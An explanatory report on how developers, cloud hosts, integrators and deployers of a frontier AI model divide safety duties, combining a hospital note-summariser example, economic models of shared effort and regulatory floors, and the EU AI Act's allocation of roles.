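# How firms that deploy a frontier AI model together divide responsibility for its safety

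## Who takes part in a joint deployment, and which safety duties there are

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually able to read and write text, at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Few of the organisations that use such a model could train one, and many have never dealt with the firm that trained it. The model reaches them through a chain of companies that each add something, such as computing power, an account system, further training or a finished product. Someone in the chain also has to keep the model from doing harm, and law, contracts and habit all affect how the firms divide this work.

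In a hypothetical but typical deployment, a laboratory (the developer) trains a language model. A cloud company (the host) runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. A software firm (the integrator) buys that access, trains the model further on medical documents so that it summarises clinical notes well, which is called fine-tuning, and sells the result under its own name. A hospital (the deployer) buys the product, and its doctors use it on the wards. The product also affects patients, who had no say in these arrangements.

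These names are not standard. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the software firm the "deployer" and the hospital the "user", while the EU's AI Act calls the hospital the deployer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) separates firms that adapt a model from firms that build it into an application; the software firm here does both. One company can also hold several positions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assigns positions separately for each incident, based on what each party did with the system that caused the harm. An organisation that used a system and had also built the part that failed appears twice.

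### Eight duties, and who is able to carry them out

Most of the safety work in such a chain falls under eight headings: testing for hazards before release, safeguards in the model itself, filters on inputs and outputs, vetting of customers, monitoring for abuse, protection of the model's weights, incident reporting and repair, and the power to withdraw the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a voluntary guide from Berkeley (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), advises dividing tasks by ability, with each organisation taking on those for which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than the others in the chain. This is difficult because one firm often has the information while another has the control. Reed and colleagues point out that nobody has the full picture, since developers know their model's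 failure modes but not its uses, and users know the use but may not know the failure modes.

No single party can do all the hazard testing. The laboratory can test the bare model for dangerous abilities, such as help with a chemical weapon, and hold back the release if it finds them, but it cannot test the note summariser, which does not exist yet. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of a general-purpose model on its own cannot reveal concrete harms, because these depend on the users, the institution and the task. So the software firm has to test again after fine-tuning, and only the hospital can try the product on its own notes. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that a firm that modifies someone else's model may know too little about it to recognise the risks its changes have added.

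The laboratory handles safeguards in the model, since it trains the model to refuse certain requests. Some risks are hard to address anywhere else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which one measure in the model prevents more reliably than overlapping measures by every downstream firm. However, the software firm can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model, and Williams and colleagues note that modifications can raise risk whether or not anyone intends it.

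Filters are separate programs that read the user's text before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user. The host normally runs them and the integrator adjusts them. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the standard setting blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity and above. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes the setting that blocks content of low severity and above as the strictest, but Microsoft's newer overview of the same filters labels it "Least restrictive". An integrator that relies on that label could loosen a filter while meaning to tighten it.

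The software firm and the hospital know whether a filter suits clinical notes, but the host does not. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a situation close to the example. His firm makes documentation software for doctors and was extending it to psychiatrists. He reports that the self-harm filter kept blocking routine phrases, such as a note that a patient denied suicidal thoughts, even after the firm had relaxed the settings as far as it could. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter could not tell a clinical assessment from an expression of intent, and that customers could not switch it off themselves, though Microsoft allowed narrow exceptions for controlled clinical settings. This is one firm's account of its own trouble, but it clearly describes a firm that understood the error and had no power to correct it.

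The host can use account and payment details to vet customers. Microsoft lets customers use Anthropic's Claude models through Azure only if they have a paid subscription with a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells the models. For the restricted Mythos models, Microsoft leaves the decision on access entirely to Anthropic. Neither company can see which person is using the model. The software firm knows which hospitals it has sold to, but only the hospital knows which of its staff have a login.

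Monitoring for abuse requires access to prompts and answers over time, and who has that access depends on the hosting arrangement. When customers use a model through what Azure calls serverless deployment, Microsoft processes the text itself and does not pass it to the model's maker, so the maker cannot monitor it for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* (Foundry is Azure's catalogue of models), however, Anthropic operates the Claude service itself, even on Microsoft's machines, and its safety systems retain flagged text for Anthropic to review.

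That review is a drawback for customers with confidential data. InfoQ (2026) interprets Microsoft's documentation to mean that flagged text can leave Azure. It also quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how its data is handled. Anthropic states that text retained from Azure-hosted deployments stays on Azure infrastructure. A hospital might object either way, because a company it has no contract with may read its patients' notes.

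The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Whoever stores the weights must guard them. In the example, that is the laboratory and, if it keeps a copy, the cloud company. The hospital can do little to help beyond protecting its passwords. If the laboratory publishes the weights, this duty ends, because nobody can recall the copies.

Incidents come to light where the system is used. In the clinical example, a doctor notices that a summary omits an allergy but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the base model, the fine-tuning, a filter or the original note. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and similar machines, recommends a record that links each event to the model's identity, the safety settings, the human interventions and the history of updates. In the doctor's case, three or four firms hold pieces of that record, and whichever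 of them made the faulty part is responsible for repairing it. The firms may be reluctant to look for the fault, since Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance.

All four firms have some power to withdraw the model, but the reach of that power differs greatly. The hospital can stop using the product, the software firm can take it off the market, the host can cut off all of its own customers, and the laboratory can end the service everywhere unless it has released the weights. The firms tend to learn of a harm on the wards in the same order, so the firm with the widest power is likely to hear last. Barrett and colleagues list deciding in advance who is responsible for switching a system off as a high-priority step.

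### Performing, answering and paying

People who ask which firm is "responsible" may be asking who performs a duty, who answers to a regulator for it, or who pays if it fails. These can be three different firms. In the example, the cloud company runs the self-harm filter. If the filter fails and a patient is harmed, a health regulator would probably question the hospital first, and a court might order the software firm to pay.

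An organisation can be responsible for a decision even if an automated system made it. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay with a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held that an organisation that uses such a system and acts on its output is responsible for the result. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated organisation and add duties for suppliers in proportion to their knowledge and control. Microsoft, itself a supplier, paid for their research project. *Regulating AI Agents* expresses more caution about leaving much of the responsibility with the customer, because software suppliers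 have in some settings shifted risk management onto users who had no practical control over the risk.

Separate rules decide who pays for an injury. Wang and colleagues explain that under product liability law, every seller in the chain can be liable to the injured person, and the court lets the sellers settle afterwards who bears the cost. The maker of a component is normally not liable if the component was sound and the maker took no substantial part in fitting it into the product. This rule assumes that the component can still be told apart from the product, but once the software firm has fine-tuned the model, nobody can separate the laboratory's part of the summariser from the software firm's. Wang and colleagues therefore expect longer and more expensive lawsuits. Recording the software firm as the system's owner would not remove the difficulty, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026)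 points out, such a record does not by itself make a downstream firm responsible for layers it cannot control.

### What it means to fix a duty in advance

A duty is fixed in advance if a binding or published text makes clear, before anything goes wrong, which firm must carry out the task and under what circumstances. A court can also decide who was responsible afterwards, but by then the time to run the test or read the log has passed.

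Safety duties can be set by statute, by contract or by a company's own policy. A statute can bind firms without their agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. A contract binds only its parties. The hospital has a contract with the software firm, the software firm with the cloud company, and the cloud company with the laboratory, so a promise by the laboratory extends to the hospital only if the cloud company and the software firm each repeat it in their own contracts. A company's own policy is the quickest to write and the easiest to change, because the company needs nobody else's consent.

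Microsoft's rule on switching off filters is a policy in this sense, though it operates alongside a contract. Any customer may adjust the thresholds, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off. In December 2025 the documentation for the older version of Foundry restricted full control to "managed" customers and said that nobody could currently become one. By June 2026 Microsoft was also admitting customers and partners in an eligible programme. An integrator like Müller's could then apply for full control, which it could not do before, and Microsoft could make this change alone.

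### How one setting moves a duty

The configuration is the set of choices a partner makes about the model and its version, any fine-tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), the filters, the tools the model may use, the logging and where processing takes place. Each choice can shift work from one firm to another.

Suppose the software firm gets permission to turn off the self-harm filter for its summariser. This may be the right decision while only clinicians use the product, because the duty to screen has moved from the host to the software firm and doctors read every summary. A year later, the firm opens the same deployment to patients so they can ask questions about their own notes. The filter is still off, and nobody screens what the product writes to a suicidal patient. No firm decided that this should happen: the host agreed to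 an exemption for clinicians, the hospital assumes that the host filters everything, and the laboratory cannot see the conversations.

A gap can also open by accident. In Foundry, the filter on an agent (a program that lets the model use tools, for instance to fetch a patient's record) entirely replaces the filter on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a filter for violent content, while the agent has its own filter that covers the user's questions and the final answer but not its tools. Nothing then scans what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns, and a team that checked only the model's settings would not notice.

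The choice of model shifts more duties at once. Microsoft advertises in its *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* that customers can switch between models without changing their code, but their safety arrangements may change a good deal. Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, against its own standards. It has not evaluated the others in the catalogue, which it says include Anthropic's. It also describes its filter system as covering the models it sells directly. If the software firm moves its summariser from an OpenAI model to Claude, it therefore loses Microsoft's evaluation and can no longer count on Microsoft's filters, and Anthropic takes over the review of flagged text from Microsoft.

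Logging may also change. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, whereas Anthropic's other models can run without retention. If a product switched to Claude Fable 5, a hospital that had agreed to it on the basis that it stored nothing would now have its prompts and answers stored.

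Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety tests whichever model they choose, and this matters much more after a switch to a new model. The laboratory has tested its model, but not on these notes, and the hospital trialled only the old product. If the software firm skips the retest because its own code has not changed, nobody has tested the summariser that the doctors are now using.

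## Economic models of firms that share safety work

Firms can all neglect a safety task even though each would be better off if they all worked on it. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which means that people take too little care when somebody else bears part of the resulting losses. Bengt Holmström's "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982) covers a case much like a joint deployment, in which several parties contribute to one result and a court can see the result but not each party's contribution.

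### Two firms and one harm

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory and a software firm both work on the safety of one product, such as the summariser of clinical notes. Each unit of effort by either firm reduces expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) by 12. Firms make the easy fixes first, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A firm's total cost for e units is e², so 1 unit costs 1, 2 units cost 4 and 3 units cost 9.

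Suppose two firms each bear all the harm that their own effort affects. Each unit of effort avoids 12 of harm, and e units cost e², so the marginal cost is 2e. Each firm stops where 2e = 12, at 6 units. Together the firms avoid 144 of harm and spend 36 each, for a joint net benefit of 72. If they instead split the harm equally, each firm saves only 6 per unit of its own effort, so it stops at 3 units. Together they then avoid 72 of harm and spend 9 each, and the joint net benefit falls to 54.

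Each firm nets 27 when both put in 3 units of effort, but would net 36 if both put in 6. Neither gains by raising its effort alone. If the laboratory puts in 6 units and the software firm stays at 3, the laboratory nets 18 and the software firm 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better with 3 units than with 6 whatever its partner does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both put in 6.

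A different split does not help. If one firm bears the whole harm, it chooses 6 and the other chooses nothing, for a joint benefit of only 36. Holmström proved more generally that when effort is a matter of degree and a team shares out exactly what it gains or loses, no sharing rule leads every member to choose the efficient effort. Each member would have to bear the full effect of its own work, but the shares can only add up to one. His solution was to have an outsider take money from the team. In the example, the outsider would charge each firm the entire harm, twice the harm in total. Joint and several liability does not do this, because the injured person can collect the whole loss from either firm but only once.

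The firms could also sign a contract in which each promises 6 units of effort and pays a penalty if it delivers less. A firm that drops from 6 to 3 gains 9, so any penalty above 9 keeps it at 6 if its partner can prove the breach. If a court detects the breach only one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 90. If no court can tell 3 units from 6, no penalty works and both firms go back to 3.

Some AI safety work is easy to verify. A log can show that a filter was on, or that someone ran an agreed test on an agreed date. It is much more difficult to prove how hard the testers tried to break the model, so a firm that contracts for 200 hours of testing may get all the hours but little effort. Harm from the model is also weak evidence, because it rarely shows which firm skimped, and a firm may skimp for years without any harm occurring.

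### Giving the whole duty to one firm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, which lawyers now call the least-cost avoider. How well this rule works depends on how different the parties are. In the example, the two firms are equally able, and placing the whole cost on one of them produced the worst result so far, 36 compared with 54 for an equal split.

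Suppose that effort costs the software firm nine times as much, 9e² instead of e². An equal split then yields 30, because the software firm puts in only a third of a unit of effort while the laboratory still puts in 3. Placing the whole harm on the laboratory yields 36, out of a possible 40. Placing the whole harm on one firm therefore suits duties in which that firm has a large advantage, such as guarding the model's weights. It works poorly for hazard testing, because no single firm can do all of it.

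Much current policy advice resembles Calabresi's. In *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI tells policymakers that their measures will work better the more precisely they identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, objects to debating which single actor is best placed. In a 2026 article for Fast Company, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he argues that policymakers should ask which contributions the whole chain needs and how a rule for one company changes what the others do. The example gives some support to the institute's advice where one firm could do nearly all the useful work, and to Laufer's objection where several firms could.

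Assigning responsibility to whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply requires knowing what the harm is. Before a laboratory has trained a model, nobody knows whether it will be able to help with breaking into hospital networks, for example, or whether training or a filter would be the cheaper way to stop it. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff offered a version of the test that works better when such facts are unknown. They asked which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. Before release, that is usually the developer, since few others can examine the model. After release, it may be the host or the integrator, who can see what customers do with it. This suggests that firms should decide early who must look for dangerous abilities, but decide who must deal with each one only after it is found.

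### Contracts with gaps

In practice, no contract covers every ability that a model might turn out to have. In "Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation" (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore studied parties who cannot list every future event in a contract and so bargain again when something unlisted happens. Each party invests less beforehand because it expects that later bargaining.

Suppose the software firm could spend 10 now on testing tools built around one laboratory's models. If a later version shows an unexpected ability, the tools will save the two firms a total of 16. The contract does not cover such abilities, so the firms will have to negotiate how to split the saving, and the software firm expects to get half. It would spend 10 to get 8, so it does not build the tools, even though they are worth more than they cost.

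The outcome of bargaining between the firms depends on which of them can stop the service. Hart and Moore's "Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" (1990) treats ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In an AI deployment, the developer owns the weights and the host owns the machines, so either can stop the service. The integrator often owns neither. On this theory, it has the weakest incentive to invest in safety work that is useful for only one model, even though no other firm can test its product properly. A right to keep the old version of the model running until it has tested the new one would strengthen its bargaining position.

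Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that gaps in a contract need not matter. Parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to foresee what those events would be worth to them, and a well-designed contract can rely on those values alone. Hart and Moore replied the same year that such contracts depend on a promise never to renegotiate, which parties find hard to keep. Maskin and Tirole's objection looks even weaker for a frontier model, because the firms may have no good estimate of what a new ability would cost them.

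Advance agreements still have some use. A contract signed before training cannot name every test, but it can specify who decides what to do if an unlisted danger appears, how quickly the other firms must be told, and who may suspend the service in the meantime.

### A developer, an integrator and a regulator

Governments can also set requirements, which change how the firms behave towards each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, models this effect. Its "generalist" develops a general-purpose AI model, and its "domain specialist" (an integrator, in this report's terms) adapts that model for one market.

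The simplest version has safety as the only quality of the product. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the integrator, for both or for neither. The firms then agree how to share revenue, with a fraction δ (between 0 and 1) for the developer and the rest for the integrator. Next the developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the integrator raises it to a final level β₁. The integrator may leave it where it was but cannot lower it. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β₁. The costs rise with the square of what each firm adds, as in the earlier example, and the payoffs are:

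Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Integrator: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Either firm may also withdraw, in which case there is no product and both get zero.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the integrator, which moves last. With no floor, the integrator always adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁), however safe the model already is. The developer knows it cannot change this amount, so it adds δr/(2c₀). In the paper's numerical instance, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1. With an equal split of revenue, each firm adds 0.25, final safety is 0.5, and each firm's payoff is 0.1875. This is the earlier example on a smaller scale, with revenue in place of avoided harm. Multiplying safety by 12 and payoffs by 144 gives the earlier figures, where each firm adds 3 and nets 27.

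### How a weak floor lowers safety

The regulator now requires the integrator to deliver a final safety level of at least 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The firms were already reaching 0.5, so the rule appears to have no effect.

However, the rule also changes the developer's incentives. Without it, any cut in the developer's safety work made the final product less safe by the same amount and reduced revenue. Under the rule, the integrator has to make up any shortfall below 0.49, so if the developer does no safety work, final safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

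The integrator could refuse, but then it would get nothing. Doing all the work itself costs it 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it stays, with a payoff of about 0.005. It complies with the rule and works almost twice as hard as before, but the product is less safe than it was without the rule, an outcome Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

Laufer compares a minimum safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm to a food rule that makes restaurants, but not their suppliers, inspect every ingredient. The suppliers may then relax their own checks. This explains why the supplier does less, but not why total safety falls. That happens only if the minimum is low enough that the restaurant stops short of what the two used to achieve together.

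With an equal split, the formulas give the results below for different rules. Laufer and colleagues work out the cases with no floor and with floors on both firms. The other results are calculated from their formulas.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
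| Integrator 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Integrator 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Integrator 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.50, integrator 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety requirement for the integrator has no effect below 0.375, because the developer earns more by acting as it would without the requirement. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the requirement reduces safety, with the largest reduction at the lower end of that range. Between 0.5 and 2, it raises safety, but the developer adds only enough to keep the integrator from withdrawing, so the integrator earns nothing. Above 2, the firms abandon the product.

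Firms that foresee this outcome could agree on a different share of revenue, and Laufer and colleagues allow for that in their worked case with the 0.49 floor. The firms choose the share that maximizes their joint payoff, which gives the developer 0.8775 of the revenue. With so little revenue left, the integrator would withdraw unless the developer did half the work, so each firm adds 0.245 to safety. The developer ends with a payoff of about 0.37, the integrator with zero, and final safety is still 0.49.

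In the model, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some minimum safety requirement imposed only on the integrator provably makes the product less safe than no requirement would. The range of such harmful requirements is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

### Floors on both firms

If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1 from the integrator, each firm adds 0.5. Safety doubles and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, even though the rules only restrict what the firms can choose.

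The two firms could not have reached this result by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had done its part, the integrator would earn more by falling back to 0.25. The developer would expect this and so would not do its part. A minimum requirement for each firm removes the temptation to fall back, so Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device that both firms would be willing to pay for. They suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

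The benefit of two floors depends on their levels. Suppose the regulator raises what each firm must contribute by ε above its unregulated level. With the numbers above, each firm gains ε/2 − ε². The gain is largest at ε = 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1. It falls to zero at ε = 0.5, and beyond that both firms are worse off than with no rule. Two floors can also reduce safety if they are set too low. If the developer must reach only 0.1 and the integrator 0.45, the developer drops to 0.1 and final safety falls to 0.45.

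The table also shows that a floor of 1 on the integrator alone would make the product just as safe as the pair of floors. In this simple version, safety depends on the height of the final floor, while the developer's floor determines who does the work and the total cost. Without the developer's floor, the firms together spend about 0.59 instead of 0.5, and the integrator has no profit left to absorb a bad year. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in the model, but the developer pays for the improvement and the integrator gets most of the benefit.

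The fuller version of the model adds performance as a second quality that customers pay for. A firm that contributes α of performance and β of safety pays aα² + 2xαβ + bβ², where x is positive if work on one quality makes the other more expensive and negative if it makes the other cheaper. If customers pay p for a unit of performance and s for a unit of safety, the backfiring result holds when, for both firms, x is smaller than each of √(ab), as/p and bp/s. Under that condition, the market already leads both firms to invest in safety as well as performance, whereas if they invested nothing in safety, no floor could make matters worse.

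Laufer and colleagues prove the mutual benefit under a narrower condition, which also excludes strongly negative values of x, where safety and performance greatly help each other. In those cases, the market may already provide the safety that the two floors would require. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games with x at zero, varying the floors and the revenue share, and found both backfiring and mutual gains under all three bargaining rules they tried.

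### Testing the assumptions

The economic model represents safety as a single number and assumes that the integrator can make up any shortfall in the developer's work, though at a rising cost. This assumption is wrong for some duties, such as keeping the AI model from reproducing private training data.

Free-riding depends heavily on whether one firm's work can replace the other's. The first example can be changed so that both firms' work is needed and the harm avoided is 24 times the smaller of the two efforts. With the harm split equally, a firm whose partner puts in 6 now does best by putting in 6 as well. The firms can reach the full 72 without a penalty or a regulator. They can also get stuck at a low level of effort, because neither has a reason to do more than its partner, but a clear agreement in advance might be enough to prevent that. A written division of duties is therefore likely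 to work better when the firms' tasks depend on each other than when one firm can cover for the other.

In the model, the integrator also cannot make the technology less safe, although in practice fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's refusals. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a note and leave it for later work. If the integrator can reduce safety as well as increase it, a rule that applies only to the developer looks less attractive than it does in the table.

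In the model, both firms know all the costs and can predict each other exactly. A regulator would need much the same knowledge to avoid setting a floor that backfires, because whether a floor is weak depends on what the firms would do without it. Suppose the regulator sets the integrator's floor at 0.8. With the costs used so far, this raises safety from 0.5 to 0.8. If better methods then halve the cost of safety work for both firms, they would reach 1 without the floor, but the same floor now lowers safety to 0.8. A fixed requirement that first improves safety can therefore later reduce it, which is a serious difficulty in a field where costs and capabilities change quickly.

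The regulator in the model can also measure each firm's safety level and punish any shortfall. A court enforcing a contract on effort would need the same ability. If the regulator has it and the firms do not, perhaps because the regulator can inspect both of them, then regulation can enforce safety levels that private agreements cannot. If nobody can measure the developer's safety work, the regulator cannot enforce the floor on the developer.

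The economic model also has few players. It includes no separate host, and the hospital appears only as a source of revenue. Most of the results concern one developer and one integrator, though Laufer and colleagues plot one example with three integrators, in which a safety floor imposed only on the integrators lowered safety in all three markets. They leave the effects of competition as an open question. An integrator that can switch to another developer's model might punish a developer that cuts its safety work, if it can detect the cut.

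Rivalry among developers may push the other way. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which developers race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals slow down too. The firms in this model compete and share no product, so the result cannot be combined directly with that of Laufer and colleagues. Still, it suggests that a developer under pressure from rivals would be more tempted to leave safety work to its partners.

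The model leaves out patients and other outsiders. It counts safety only to the extent that customers pay for it, so a rule that leaves both firms better off may still leave too much harm for everyone else. A strict minimum safety standard that costs both firms money could also be worth it to the public, but the firms' payoffs cannot show whether it is.

Laufer writes in Fast Company that the model does not measure any existing law and cannot determine whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. He wants the European Commission, when it enforces the AI Act, to consider how duties on one layer affect the others. The Act places separate requirements on the providers of general-purpose models and on the firms that build applications. The model cannot show whether those requirements are weak in his sense. That would require an estimate of how safe the products would have been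 without the law, and some record of whether developers cut their own safety work once their customers had duties to meet. The paper contains neither, and many legal duties, such as keeping documentation, do not set a level of safety.

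## What the law assigns to each firm

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both developers and integrators, while California and New York have written laws that apply almost entirely to developers. Under the EU Act, a firm's duties depend on its role, which can change without a new contract, for example when the firm uses a product for a purpose the maker never intended.

### Roles in the AI Act

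The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds the remaining components, such as a user interface. A model's provider is the firm that develops it, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. The Act defines a system's provider in much the same way. In the clinical example, the laboratory is the model's provider, the software firm is the summariser's provider, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its work.

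The Act has no separate role for a cloud host. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines' examples do not cover a cloud company that rebrands and sells a laboratory's finished model. A provider must develop the model or have it developed, so rebranding alone probably does not make the host a provider.

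The division of work between firms also affects who supervises them. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, also gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, made the underlying model. If the laboratory sold its own summariser, the AI Office could examine the model and the product together. When a separate software firm sells it, a national authority normally supervises the summariser and the AI Office supervises only the model. In either case, national authorities still supervise medical devices and other regulated products.

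Most of the Act's duties for products apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or emergency patient triage. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices, or because they help to keep such products safe. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and show before sale that it meets the Act's requirements.

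The deployer has lighter duties. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions (*Article 26*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). If it is an employer, it must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system (*Article 26*, European Commission). A summariser that only drafts notes may fall outside the high-risk rules, in which case neither the software firm nor the hospital has these duties.

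### What the developer must disclose

Article 53 requires the laboratory to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which the AI Office can request, describes how the laboratory trained and tested the model, what its evaluations found and how much computing power it used. The laboratory must give the second to firms that intend to build the model into a system, even if they do not ask for it. According to the European Commission, the second set covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and formats, integration requirements, and the type and origin of the data.

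The Commission's list for downstream firms does not include test results. The documents are meant to help these firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations, so a software firm could argue that it needs the results. But only the AI Office has a clear right to them. The hospital receives nothing under Article 53, because it does not build a system.

The laboratory must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models need not prepare either set of documents unless the model poses "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most advanced models that could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

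Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties continue for as long as the model is in use. They depend on some cooperation that the Act does not require, so the firms have to arrange it by contract. A laboratory that runs its model on a cloud company's machines is responsible for the security of equipment it does not own. It must also report serious incidents, but doctors will see many of these first, and the Act does not require the hospital to tell the laboratory. Even if the hospital uses a high-risk system, its duty is to report to that system's provider and the authorities.

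### How a customer becomes a provider

Under *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended law, a firm can take over the duties of a system's provider by putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The article lets the firms allocate these duties differently by contract only in the first case.

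Suppose the hospital starts using the summariser to decide which emergency patients the doctors see first. This is a high-risk use, so the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Although it has not changed any code, the hospital now has to manage the system's risks, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

The software firm must help the hospital with this. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty to help does not override trade secret protection, and it does not apply if the software firm clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

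One sentence in the terms of sale can therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties but without a right to the information it needs. The software firm has a fair reason to include the sentence, since it never tested the product for triage. But the idea for the new use may come from doctors who have never read the terms.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The original text did not name models among the supplies it covers, although CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, takes "components" to include them. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list and made breaches of this duty, and of the duty to help a new provider,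 punishable by fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* describes both changes as part of a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials.

The list of suppliers also includes service providers, so it can cover a cloud host. Suppliers of free and open-source tools need no agreement, but this exemption excludes general-purpose models. A laboratory that lets anyone download its model therefore seems to need an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system from it, including firms it has never heard of. A standard licence with the necessary terms might be enough, but the article does not settle this.

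The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms to help smaller firms. However, lawmakers did not add models to the passage that allows this, so it still refers only to tools, services, components and processes. Article 25 leaves most of the details to negotiation, and a small software firm may find it hard to obtain testing access from a laboratory with thousands of customers.

### What applies now

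Article 25 does not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 25 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties of model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

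| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in understanding AI | System providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| Document the model and inform downstream firms | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Test, secure and report on models with systemic risk | Providers of those models | 2 August 2025 |
| Prevent certain sexual images | Mainly system providers | 2 December 2026 |
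| High-risk rules for listed uses | System providers, suppliers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | System providers, suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the summariser were a medical device, the software firm could launch it in early 2028 and keep selling the same version after August. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, although the Act does not list it as one. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, the final deadline is 2 August 2030.

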